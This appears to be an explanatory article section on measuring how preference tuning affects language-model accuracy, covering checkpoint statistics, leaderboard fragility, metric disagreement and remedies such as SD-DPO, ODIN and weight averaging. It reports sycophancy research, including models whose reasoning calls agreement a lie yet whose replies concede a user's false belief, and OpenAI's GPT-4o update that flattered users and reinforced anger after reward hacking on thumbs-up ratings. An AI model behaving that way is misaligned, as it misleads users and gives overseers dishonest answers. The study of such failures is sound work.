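Scoring several checkpoints shows when the preference score and accuracy begin to diverge. The team plots both against training steps or, better, against the KL divergence from the starting model, because runs with different learning rates or KL penalties can move very different distances from that model in the same number of steps. To estimate the KL divergence, the team has each checkpoint answer a fixed set of prompts, takes the logarithm of the ratio of the checkpoint's probability to the starting model's for each answer, and averages the results. Plotting against the square root of the KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did, spreads out the early checkpoints. If the probabilities are not available, training steps are adequate for a single run.

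Sahoo and Shenk report the KL divergence and the reward alongside the early drop in accuracy on their 84 separate questions:

| Training step | KL divergence | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The first drop in accuracy is only five questions and could easily be chance. The third point makes the decline more believable. Judging by the KL divergence, the decline began while the model was still very close to its starting point.

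A smooth curve can give false confidence, however. Each checkpoint answers the same questions, so the curve's fluctuations reflect only prediction noise, not data noise. Wang compares two training runs on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with one run ahead throughout. With one answer per problem, the paired difference was only 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each problem's marks over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. A team that already saves checkpoints can get this gain in precision without extra training, as long as the model is not changing quickly over those checkpoints.

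The items used to choose a checkpoint should not also be used to measure it. If ten checkpoints are equally accurate and their scores have independent errors of 0.7 points, the highest score will overstate that checkpoint's accuracy by about 1.1 points on average. Half the items can be used to choose the checkpoint and the other half for the final comparison.

The difference between the tuned model and the control model needs its own interval, because one loss can be significant and the other not without the two models differing significantly. Suppose the starting model scores 78.0%, the control 77.0% and the tuned model 75.5%, and only the tuned model's loss is significant. If the control alone answers 50 items correctly and the tuned model alone answers 35, the tuned model's score minus the control's is −1.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 0.3. That interval includes zero, so the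 evidence that style caused the tuned model's loss is much weaker than the evidence that a loss occurred.

All these intervals describe particular saved models. Tuning the same model again on the same data gives a somewhat different result if the random seed changes, because the seed determines details such as the order of the examples. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found significant differences on one question-answering benchmark more often than chance would explain. Significant differences appeared less often on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. A single run can therefore show that a particular tuned model got worse, but a team needs several runs to claim that the tuning method makes models worse.

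### Two votes out of 57,477

For the MIT and IBM study *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to make two GPT-4 preview models swap first and second place. In both votes, one of these models had lost to a much weaker one. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, quoted in The Decoder, suggests that the voters may have misclicked or not been paying attention.

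The result depends on choosing the most damaging votes. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. The result also depends on how close the top models are. Without any of the second-placed model's battles, overturning the leader required removing 38 votes. Arena also publishes ranks that treat models with overlapping intervals as tied, and changing the top group in those ranks required removing 29 votes, still only 0.05% of the total.

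The finding is a good reason to ignore a rise of one or two places on a leaderboard after tuning. It matters little for a direct comparison between two checkpoints with a clear result. In the worked example, you would have to remove 81 of the tuned model's 290 wins to put the starting model ahead, and about 40 to bring 50% into the interval. If the tuned model had won 251 comparisons to 249, removing three wins would put the starting model ahead, but the ordinary interval, from about 46% to 55%, already includes 50%, so you wouldn't name a winner anyway.

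Unlike this removal test, a confidence interval estimates how much the result would vary with a new random sample of votes. The usual calculation assumes that the votes are independent, but Huang and colleagues point out that the same or similar people may cast many of them. A team that hires 20 people to judge 25 prompts each should therefore calculate its error by rater as well as by prompt. It can also recalculate the win rate leaving out each rater in turn, to see whether one person's taste produced the result.

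Deleting votes that look wrong is a poor remedy. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 about the two decisive votes, and both times it favoured the answer the voter hadn't chosen. A team that removed every vote its LLM judge disagreed with would measure the judge's preferences instead of people's.

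## How should a disagreement between the two metrics be read?

Preference scores and capability benchmarks often agree across very different models, but there is much less reason to expect them to agree between two versions of one model. If a tuned model wins more comparisons but answers fewer benchmark questions correctly, the result is not necessarily a mistake. Such a disagreement can have at least eight causes.

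### How closely the scores agree across models

The strongest agreement between the two metrics comes from a study of only four models, *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025). It tested the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 160 benchmarks. About 2,100 paid annotators compared the models' responses with GPT-3.5's on more than 13,000 prompts and conversations. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings, and regressions fitted to three of the models predicted the fourth's ratings fairly well. But ratings for safety and for handling adversarial prompts correlated negatively with most benchmarks, and ratings for language assistance and open question answering were uncorrelated with them.

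Four models from one family are weak evidence because the larger ones tend to be better at almost everything. The study also paired each benchmark with 55 categories of human rating, for a total of 8,800 pairings. Two unrelated rankings of four models have a one in 24 chance of matching exactly, so chance alone would produce more than 360 perfect matches. The researchers warn against overinterpreting predictions from so few models.

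*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports far weaker agreement in a much larger comparison, which used 4,364 models from a public leaderboard. The researchers averaged each model's results on five benchmarks and checked whether the model with the higher average in each pair was also the preferred one. Among models above 13 billion parameters, this was true of 48% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The rank correlations ran from 0.04 to 0.37. Scores on the single benchmark task that best matched the preferences picked the preferred model in 61% to 69% of pairs. Weighting every question by how well it predicted preferences among smaller models raised this to between 62% and 78%. The benchmarks therefore contain information about preferences that is lost in a plain average.

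However, Gutierrez and colleagues used reward models instead of human voters to score each language model's answers to the IFEval prompts. The plain average matched one reward model about as well as chance would, and the others somewhat better. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from faults in the reward models, including a bias towards style.

*RSI Arena* covers fewer models but uses votes from real people. Ten AI agents each tuned a copy of the same pretrained model, and people at a conference and online compared the results. The correlation between benchmark progress and human ratings was 0.73. WildBench had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.95, but it relies on an LLM judge, so it is also a preference metric. Scores on competition mathematics did not track the votes, and the model with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, came eighth of ten.

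### Why two checkpoints can still disagree

In the second stage of the same experiment, each agent received the votes on its model and trained it for three more days. The correlation between changes in benchmark scores and changes in human ratings was −0.19. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.5, so the true relationship could be moderately positive or strongly negative. Human ratings clearly moved more than the benchmarks did. After style control, the median model gained 28 points in human rating relative to the version tuned by NVIDIA, which developed the pretrained model. The median change on the benchmarks was only 2% of the gap between the pretrained model and NVIDIA's version.

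A simple calculation explains how scores can agree across models and not across checkpoints. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of general ability and something specific to the benchmark, and a preference score is the sum of general ability and something specific to style. If the two specific parts are independent and vary equally, then

correlation = Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(specific part))

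Across models of many sizes and generations, general ability might have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the part of each score specific to its metric might have a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between the two metrics would then be 0.92. Preference tuning changes general ability much less. If ability has a standard deviation of only 1 point among the checkpoints of one model, and the specific parts still have one of 3, the correlation drops to 0.10. It can become negative if the tuning that improves style also lowers accuracy.

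Machine translation researchers met this problem with BLEU, a widely used automatic score that measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that BLEU's correlation with human ratings of English–Kazakh systems fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when unusually good or bad systems were excluded. Those few systems had made BLEU look more reliable than it was for the rest.

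The same thing happens when an LLM judge replaces human voters. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found that judges could reproduce Arena's overall ranking with a correlation above 0.9, but agreement declined sharply for models with similar ratings. They had excluded pairs that Arena's own votes couldn't separate, so noisy votes don't fully explain the decline. They also note that developers commonly use such judges to compare checkpoints tuned from one pretrained model, where judges are least reliable.

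Even the sign of a correlation can depend on which models a study includes. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, used the same leaderboard as Gutierrez and colleagues to compare scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. The correlation between the two scores was about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a subset of 188 mostly well-known ones. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to differences in model size, but the correlations still had opposite signs after they adjusted for size. How the 188 models ended up in the subset probably matters too.

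### The four possible patterns

The table lists the likely explanations for each combination of changes in the two scores after tuning. A score counts as up or down only if the interval for its change excludes zero.

| Preference | Accuracy | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | A real improvement, tuning data that resembles the benchmark, or a new answer format that the scoring program reads more easily |
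| Up | Down | Style overfitting, a trade-off that users want, or a fault in one of the measurements |
| Down | Up | Curt answers, more refusals, corrections that users dislike, or a judge biased towards the old style |
| Down | Down | Too much training, unsuitable data, or the wrong chat template during testing |

When both scores fall, the cause is often mechanical, and reading a few answers from successive checkpoints may show when the problem began. If accuracy rises while preference falls, the team should find out who objects and why. People may object to a medical assistant because it has started to correct its users, which may be an improvement, or because it has stopped explaining its answers, which may not be.

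### Testing the explanations for a gain in preference and a loss in accuracy

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to extract the answer | Mark both models' saved answers again by hand or with a more flexible program | The loss shrinks |
| Truncation | Repeat every answer that reached the token limit with a higher limit | Missing answers appear |
| More abstention | Count right, wrong and declined answers separately | Declined answers rise and wrong ones don't |
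| Faulty benchmark | Check the answer key for each discordant item without seeing the models' answers | The losses fall mostly on items with a wrong key |
| Different prompts | Ask raters to compare the answers to the benchmark questions | The tuned model has no advantage there |
| Noise | Test both models on new items of the same kind | The loss doesn't recur |
| Style overfitting | Rewrite both models' answers in one plain style and compare them again | The win rate returns to about 50% |
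| A trade-off users want | Show raters the verified errors and ask them to choose again | They still choose the tuned model |

Extraction failures take the least work to check and can change the conclusion. In the worked example from the previous section, the tuned model got 60 of 1,000 items newly wrong and 35 newly right, a loss of 2.5 points. Suppose someone reads the 60 answers and finds that 18 are correct but state the result in a sentence the scoring program couldn't parse. That leaves 42 items newly wrong and shrinks the loss to 0.7 points. The standard error is now √(77 − 0.049) / 1,000, or 0.88 points, and the 95% interval runs from −2.4 to +1.0.

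Chance alone would now produce an imbalance at least this large, in either direction, about half the time. But the model may still have been harmed. The 90% interval extends to a loss of 2.1 points, so the model narrowly fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points. The new marking should also cover all 2,000 answers, including those to the 185 questions that both models seemed to miss, because some of those answers may be correct too.

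In *RSI Arena*, the model tuned by an agent called MiniMax M3.1 Flash lost 18 points of benchmark progress in the second stage, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring programs expected. Such a model has become worse at following a format but hasn't necessarily forgotten anything. That matters if other software will read its answers, but makes little difference in conversation. Formatting doesn't explain every change, since the same model's score for harmful help on the safety test StrongREJECT rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

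The same researchers guarded against truncation by regenerating every answer that hit the limit with a budget of 65,536 tokens. A higher limit shows whether the model can reach an answer. If users will have the lower limit, though, the original score better reflects what they will experience, and the longer answers are a real drawback of the tuning.

When preference has gone up, a rise in abstention is a less likely explanation for a fall in accuracy, because raters usually dislike refusals. It is more plausible if the tuned model declines warmly and at length, or gives general advice instead of the fact it was asked for. The loss in accuracy is then real, but it may be acceptable if the model guessed before tuning.

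Wrong answer keys can reverse a comparison as well as blur it. If a benchmark of common misconceptions marks one of them as correct, a model that learns the truth appears to get worse. The person checking the keys should look up the answer to each discordant question before seeing what either model wrote, because a fluent answer can persuade the checker too.

Noise is easy to underestimate when a benchmark looks large. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, and all twelve gave the same result on 148 of them. Those questions can't help rank the models, which leaves only 258 that can. Of the 66 possible pairs of models, only 15 or 16 still differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons.

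If the loss remains after these checks, the next step is to collect preferences on the benchmark questions. Suppose the tuned model wins 60% of comparisons on the questions that both models get right. If it also wins about 60% on the 42 questions that it alone gets wrong, raters either don't notice the errors or don't care about them. If it wins only 20% of those, raters do notice, and its overall advantage must come from other answers. With 42 questions, the margin of error is about 15 points, which is small enough to distinguish 60% from 20% but not from 50%.

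The rewriting test then separates style from content. A third model rewrites both answers at the same length and in the same neutral tone, and a person checks a sample to confirm that no claim was lost. If the tuned model's win rate falls from 58% to 50% on the rewritten answers, its advantage came from style. Together with a confirmed loss of accuracy, that is good evidence of style overfitting. If the win rate stays near 58%, the tuned model's answers probably contain something that raters value, such as an extra step in an explanation, even though more of the answers are wrong.

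Users may knowingly accept some loss of accuracy. Someone drafting a wedding speech may prefer a lively assistant that occasionally gets a date wrong, because they will check the dates anyway. An ordinary vote can't show whether users knowingly accept this trade-off, since the voter may not know about the error. In the last test in the table, raters therefore learn what is wrong before they choose.

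Users may also differ widely even when a majority prefers one model. *SlopBench* (2026) cites work by Garbacea and colleagues, who fitted a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena voters. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall one was only 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 under Elo. The large gap between the methods suggests that many voters had cast too few votes for a stable ranking, so the lower figure probably exaggerates how much people disagree. Still, a team could offer a lively style as an option if some of its users want it and others need accuracy.

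### Knowledge that is lost and knowledge the model doesn't state

A confirmed loss of accuracy can mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that it still has it but gives a different answer. Both may produce the same benchmark score. There are also cases between the two, because tuning can make a fact harder to retrieve without removing it.

The basic test is to ask the failed questions again under conditions that make the right answer easier to give. The evaluator can remove the user's opinion, offer a list of options, or tell the model that a wrong guess carries no penalty. Because the evaluator chose questions the tuned model had just missed, it will get some right by luck on a second try. The evaluator should therefore repeat the original questions unchanged first. If the model gets 10 of the 42 right on a simple repeat and 26 right when told that a wrong guess carries no penalty,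 only the extra 16 suggest knowledge that its original answers didn't show.

If token probabilities are available, the evaluator can start both models' answers with the same words, such as "The answer is", and compare the probability each model gives to the correct continuation. The shared opening matters because a model tuned to begin with a friendly remark gives a low probability to any bare answer, even if it would go on to answer correctly. If the probability of the correct continuation falls from 60% to 50%, tuning has preserved most of the model's knowledge of the fact, but if it falls to 1%, the fact is probably lost, or at least very hard to elicit.

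Another test, from *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), gives a model back its own correct reasoning. The paper studied models that answer questions about images and give in when a user pushes a wrong answer. For cases where a model had given in under all five of the study's conditions, the researchers replaced the reasoning it had written under pressure with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure. They left the user's message in place and let the model produce only a final answer. This removed most of the sycophancy on MathVision, where questions need several steps of mathematics, but helped much less on PathVQA, where questions about medical images need less derivation.

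This test shows where the failure occurred. In the mathematics problems, the pressure mainly affected the reasoning, and the wrong answer followed from that. In many of the medical questions, the model was given sound reasoning and still deferred to the user. Recovery doesn't prove that the model could have worked out the answer under pressure, because the restored reasoning supplies most of the answer.

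### SPINE

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same kind of deference in longer conversations. It uses 100 questions that assume something false and 100 requests for advice that assume a stereotype. A second language model plays a user who is sure of the false belief. After each of the tested model's replies, it sends a new one-sentence objection, choosing from 24 tactics such as appeals to popularity, appeals to emotion and plain contradiction. A judge scores every reply from 4, for firmly holding the correct position, to 0, for stating the false belief as a general truth. The conversation ends at a score of 0 or after 25 turns.

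If the model doesn't state the correct position in its first reply, before any pressure, a later mistake isn't evidence of sycophancy, because the model may not have known the answer. The table shows the results for the false assumptions. The rates of giving in include the models' failures in the first reply.

| Model | No correct position in first reply | Gave way by turn 5 | Gave way by turn 25 | Correct position still in the reasoning |
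|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | Reasoning not available |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 83% |

Lack of knowledge explains little of this. DeepSeek V4 Pro first answered 92 questions correctly, then gave way on 84 of them. The last column comes from the reasoning text that some models write before each reply. Tang and colleagues had another model check whether the correct position still appeared in that text when the reply conceded. It did in 50% to 89% of cases across four models and both kinds of question. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek's reasoning text described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply agreed without the correction.

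These cases are good evidence that the models still had the correct information, and they match the pattern that warmth training made more common in the Nature study. They are weaker evidence about why the models conceded. Tang and colleagues describe the models as choosing to please the user, but a model's written reasoning can include a fact without showing what produced the reply. The simulated user was also unusually persistent. When the researchers used fixed scripts instead, DeepSeek conceded by turn 5 on 20% of the questions rather than 50%.

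A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88% of a sample of 100 replies, but checked only whether the model had given in, not whether its reasoning still supported the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, so its results may be biased.

The judge's score fell after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 20% to 26% for the other types of tactic. The simulated user chose its tactics in response to the conversation, so it may have used emotional appeals when a model was already starting to give in. A team could settle whether the appeals caused the more frequent drops by assigning tactics at random. It would also need to test its starting model to see how much of the sycophancy came from preference tuning. Tang and colleagues tried a similar comparison using the pretrained version of Olmo3-7b, a small open model, and two versions with further training.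 But the pretrained version often repeated one reply, so its results can't be compared directly with the others'.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Both kinds of score can improve while a model gets worse in a way that neither measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger, encourage impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions.

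OpenAI had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse by favouring agreeable answers. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

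Before launch, the model generally did well in OpenAI's usual offline evaluations, which test abilities such as mathematics and coding as well as chat performance and personality. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone. OpenAI hadn't explicitly told testers to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch evaluations measured it.

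OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to give more weight to the good numbers or to the unease of some testers. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

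Neither post gives scores, so they don't show whether the update changed factual accuracy. The preference data offered little protection because the A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just used as a reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training produces more flattery and the test results improve. A preference metric is a much better check on tuning when its judgments come from a different source than the reward.

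In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' ratings and then overoptimised against it, although OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. He also quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer. Prompt writers were the judges in both the thumbs-up ratings and the A/B tests, and they are the judges in Arena's votes. A team can test for the effect by showing the same pairs of answers to people who didn't write the prompts. If the prompt writers prefer the tuned model and the outsiders don't, flattery is a likely reason, though the prompt writers may also know better what they needed.

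Lambert raises the possibility that the new model was a better assistant for most requests and a bad one only for personal reflection and debate. An average over all users would then have been correct but misleading. Reporting the preference score separately for personal advice would not have helped much if users in distress liked being agreed with, so the team would also have needed to test directly how the model responded to them.

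OpenAI changed its launch rules after the rollback. Before, the tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its measurements of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Under the new rules, problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can stop a launch even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is a rough measurement or testers' judgment. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider testing some updates early with volunteers.

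The length of such a sycophancy test affects what it can find. On SPINE's questions about stereotypes, OpenAI's much later GPT-5.6 Terra never gave way in the first five turns, but by turn 25 it had given way on 20% of the questions.

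## Which changes to training remove the loss?

Once a team has confirmed that tuning reduced accuracy, it can look for the cause by changing one part of the training and tuning again. If accuracy recovers and the preference score stays the same, that part was probably responsible. A recovery with a lower preference score is weaker evidence, because many remedies also keep the model closer to its starting point, and a model that has barely changed will have lost little accuracy whatever the cause.

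### Pairs that differ only in style

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, studied a case in which ordinary DPO pushes a model away from correct answers. They first trained Llama 3 8B on synthetic text about 265 long articles from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. They then built 52,582 preference pairs, in which the preferred answer was a reference answer and the rejected answer was the model's own. About two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually right and differed from the reference only in length, format or wording, but DPO lowers their probability too.

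To find these pairs, the researchers had an LLM judge score the factual accuracy of each rejected answer from 0 to 1, and treated scores of 0.5 or more as correct. Given only the two answers, the judge classed about 11% of the rejected ones as wrong. The share rose to 33% when the judge was also given the article and the researchers marked down generic answers.

Deleting the style-only pairs would not solve the problem, because the remaining pairs have the same difference in style. Style-debiased DPO (SD-DPO) instead trains on the style-only pairs in reverse. Write m for the quantity that DPO tries to increase, log[π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)] − log[π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)], and p for the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. The loss is then

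- −log σ(βm) if the rejected answer is wrong
- −[p/(1 − p)] × log σ(−βm) if the rejected answer is right

With 100 wrong answers among 300 pairs, p is 1/3 and the weight on the reversed pairs is 1/2. The 100 ordinary pairs push the model towards the reference style, and the 200 reversed pairs each push it away with half the force, so the two effects cancel. The factual training signal from the 100 ordinary pairs remains. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is about the same in both groups.

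The table compares SD-DPO with other methods on QuALITY's four-option questions, with all methods trained at the same learning rate (the size of each training step). SamPO is a version of DPO that counts the same number of tokens from each answer, which removes the influence of length.

| Training | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Final answers in the required format | Average final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
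| Starting model | 56.2% | 56.2% | 95.4% | 28 words |
| DPO | 56.0% | 54.6% | 97.1% | 15 words |
| IPO | 55.7% | 46.0% | 54.8% | 19 words |
| KTO | 56.1% | 54.5% | 100.0% | 2 words |
| SamPO | 57.3% | 57.3% | 99.6% | 2 words |
| SD-DPO | 59.2% | 58.0% | 93.4% | 382 words |

SD-DPO's lead depends on the scoring, because these accuracies leave out answers in the wrong format. If those answers counted as wrong, the starting model would score about 53.6% and SD-DPO's best checkpoint about 55.1%, halving SD-DPO's gain. SamPO would then come first with 57.1%. Length may therefore explain more of DPO's failure than Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude.

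Their second experiment gives better evidence about the cause. It used AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year. Ordinary DPO lowered Llama's accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, while SD-DPO raised it to 98.2%. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other models, and DPO did the most damage where the most rejected answers were right:

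| Model | Rejected answers that were right | Change after DPO (points) | Change after SD-DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | −35.9 | +4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | −14.7 | +9.7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 27% | −1.1 | +23.2 |

Three models can't establish a precise relationship, but this is the pattern to expect if penalising correct answers caused the loss.

SD-DPO requires a judge's verdict on every pair, and AToKE had 387,287 pairs. It also makes answers much longer. At the end of training on QuALITY, 14% of answers repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara report no preference metric, so their results don't show whether people would like the new answers. The preferred answers also came from a language model's reference solutions, not from raters. The experiments therefore show how DPO can damage accuracy when pairs mix style with fact, but not how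 often this happens with real preference data.

### Training less

Balancing the style of the pairs did not prevent a second problem, a sharp drop in accuracy late in training. At the learning rate in the original DPO paper, this happened with DPO, IPO, KTO and SD-DPO. DPO finished 5.8 points below its best checkpoint, and SD-DPO finished 6.1 points below its best. Halving the learning rate reduced these drops to 1.4 and 1.2 points. SamPO had no late drop, but the researchers ran it only at the lower rate, so its accuracy may also drop at the higher one.

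Yamamoto and Kawahara treat early stopping, filtering out pairs and a lower learning rate as interchangeable remedies. They kept the learning rate constant and went through the data once, so the total change to the model was roughly proportional to

learning rate × number of steps

Stopping after 1,500 of 3,000 steps, removing half the pairs, or halving the learning rate all halve the product of learning rate and number of steps. A model trained on a quarter of the data and a checkpoint saved a quarter of the way through a full run differed by 0.9 points, about as much as two repeats of the same run differ.

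The equivalence is looser for the learning rate. SD-DPO scored 59.2% at the lower rate after half the data, so if the equivalence were exact, it would have scored about the same at the higher rate after a quarter. No checkpoint reported for the higher rate exceeded 56.6%, although variation between training seeds could account for the gap. Filtering also changes which pairs the model learns from. At the higher rate, DPO never exceeded 52.8% when trained on all the pairs, but it reached 56.5% after the researchers removed pairs whose rejected answer the judge had marked correct.

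None of these measures made ordinary DPO clearly better than the starting model. The best of nine combinations of filter and learning rate gained 0.6 points, well within the variation between seeds. Training less avoided most of the damage, but only the methods that changed what the model learned from each pair produced a larger gain. For a team that already scores its checkpoints, stopping early is the remedy that takes the least extra work.

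### Correcting for length

Earlier work concentrated on length. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtracted α points of reward for each token, which changes the DPO loss to

−log σ(βm + α × (length of w − length of l))

At the start of training, m is zero and ordinary DPO weights every pair equally. With α = 0.01, a pair whose preferred answer is 20 tokens longer gets about 10% less weight, and a pair whose preferred answer is 20 tokens shorter gets about 10% more. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which length could explain the choice.

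The researchers tuned Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters. In their dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, yet models tuned with ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long. The tuned model's implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on the training answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variation on the model's own new answers. A team that checked for length bias only on its preference data would have missed most of it.

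With the length term, answers stayed much closer to the starting model's length, and win rates as judged by GPT-4 did not change significantly. Among models with answers of similar length, those trained with the term had win rates 15% to 20% higher. On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, after its answers had nearly doubled in length. The model trained with the length term improved throughout two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and less than 40% of ordinary DPO's KL divergence.

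Park and colleagues report only preference results, so their experiment can't show whether the length term protects accuracy. SamPO's results on QuALITY suggest that correcting for length can help, but they don't include a preference metric. The length term takes almost no compute, but a team has to choose α, and the term doesn't correct for tone, flattery or formatting. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposed another length correction and reported answers 10% to 40% shorter, with better performance, especially in reasoning. SimPO, which Raheja and Pochhi include in their 2026 survey, divides each answer's log probability by the answer's length.

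*ODIN* (2024) moved the correction into the reward model, which has one output for quality and one for length. The sum of the two predicts the raters' choices. Training makes the length output correlate with answer length and keeps the quality output from correlating with it. Developers discard the length output before reinforcement learning.

ODIN's reward model predicted raters' choices slightly less accurately than an ordinary one, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of test pairs. The published accuracies imply that the ordinary model did so in about 78% and ODIN's in about 73%, so ODIN's training removed only part of the excess preference for length. This is probably because the training removes the correlation between reward and length across answers to many different prompts, which can leave a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

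The *ODIN* experiments include both preference scores and capability benchmarks. Eight students compared answers of similar length and preferred those from models trained with ODIN to those from models trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The benchmark results below are for two models tuned from Vicuna 7B, both with answers averaging about 260 tokens.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
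|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 36.9 | 37.6 | 37.1 |
| DROP (reading) | 29.0 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 49.8 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 32.7 | 33.7 | 34.6 |

Training with the ordinary reward model barely lowered these scores, so ODIN had little loss to remove. The experiment supports ODIN as a way to improve preference without harming these scores, and it requires only one extra output in the reward model. The experiment provides little evidence about whether length bias reduces accuracy.

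### Averaging the weights

A team can also repair a tuned model without training it again. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, took a weighted average of each parameter in the starting and tuned models:

averaged parameter = (1 − α) × starting value + α × tuned value

If tuning raises a parameter from 0.20 to 0.30, α = 0.5 gives 0.25. The researchers tested this mainly on OpenLLaMA 3B, tuned on data about helpfulness and harmlessness. As the reward rose during tuning, scores for translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while scores for common-sense question answering first rose and then fell.

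Averaging recovered some of the lost ability but lowered the reward. Early stopping, penalizing changes to the weights, and training only a small set of added parameters had the same trade-off, but averaging gave a better combination of reward and benchmark scores than nearly all of them. It also beat InstructGPT's remedy, mixing in pretraining text, on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much pretraining text as tuning data.

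Lin and colleagues suggest that the two models rely on partly different internal features and that the averaged model can use both. As evidence, they found that averaging only the lower layers, which process the text first, improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They then developed a method that chooses a separate α for each group of layers.

The better trade-off is consistent with the idea that tuning overwrote abilities the starting model still had. But averaging also partly undoes every other change from tuning, including any change in style, so the result doesn't show which part of training caused the loss. Averaging also requires access to both sets of weights and testing several values of α. Reward is a weaker measure of preference than new human votes, although the researchers added comparisons by GPT-4 when they tested Mistral 7B.

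### Preferring the more factual answer

If preference data reduces accuracy because raters overlook errors, adding pairs in which the preferred answer is more factual should help. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that whether such pairs help depends on who writes the preferred answers. They tuned Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and measured FActScore, the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports.

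| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | FActScore before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own, with higher FActScores | The model's own, with lower FActScores | 37.9 | 41.6 |
| Written with the help of retrieved documents | The model's own | 35.7 | 23.5 |

The answers written with retrieved documents were much more accurate, but training on them raised the number of false claims per biography from 24 to 35. The researchers attribute the increase to facts in these answers that the model had not learned before. They say the model learned to state such details and made them up when it had no documents. Yamamoto and Kawahara avoided much of this problem by training their models on the relevant facts before using DPO.

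Lin and colleagues tuned Llama 2 70B to follow general requests. They used a model to identify the prompts that call for facts, then changed training for those prompts in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they replaced human-written answers with answers from the pretrained model. In DPO, they added pairs of the tuned model's answers with the highest and lowest scores for factual accuracy, but dropped a pair if the two answers differed much in how well they followed the instruction. This filter helps keep training for factual accuracy separate from training for helpfulness.

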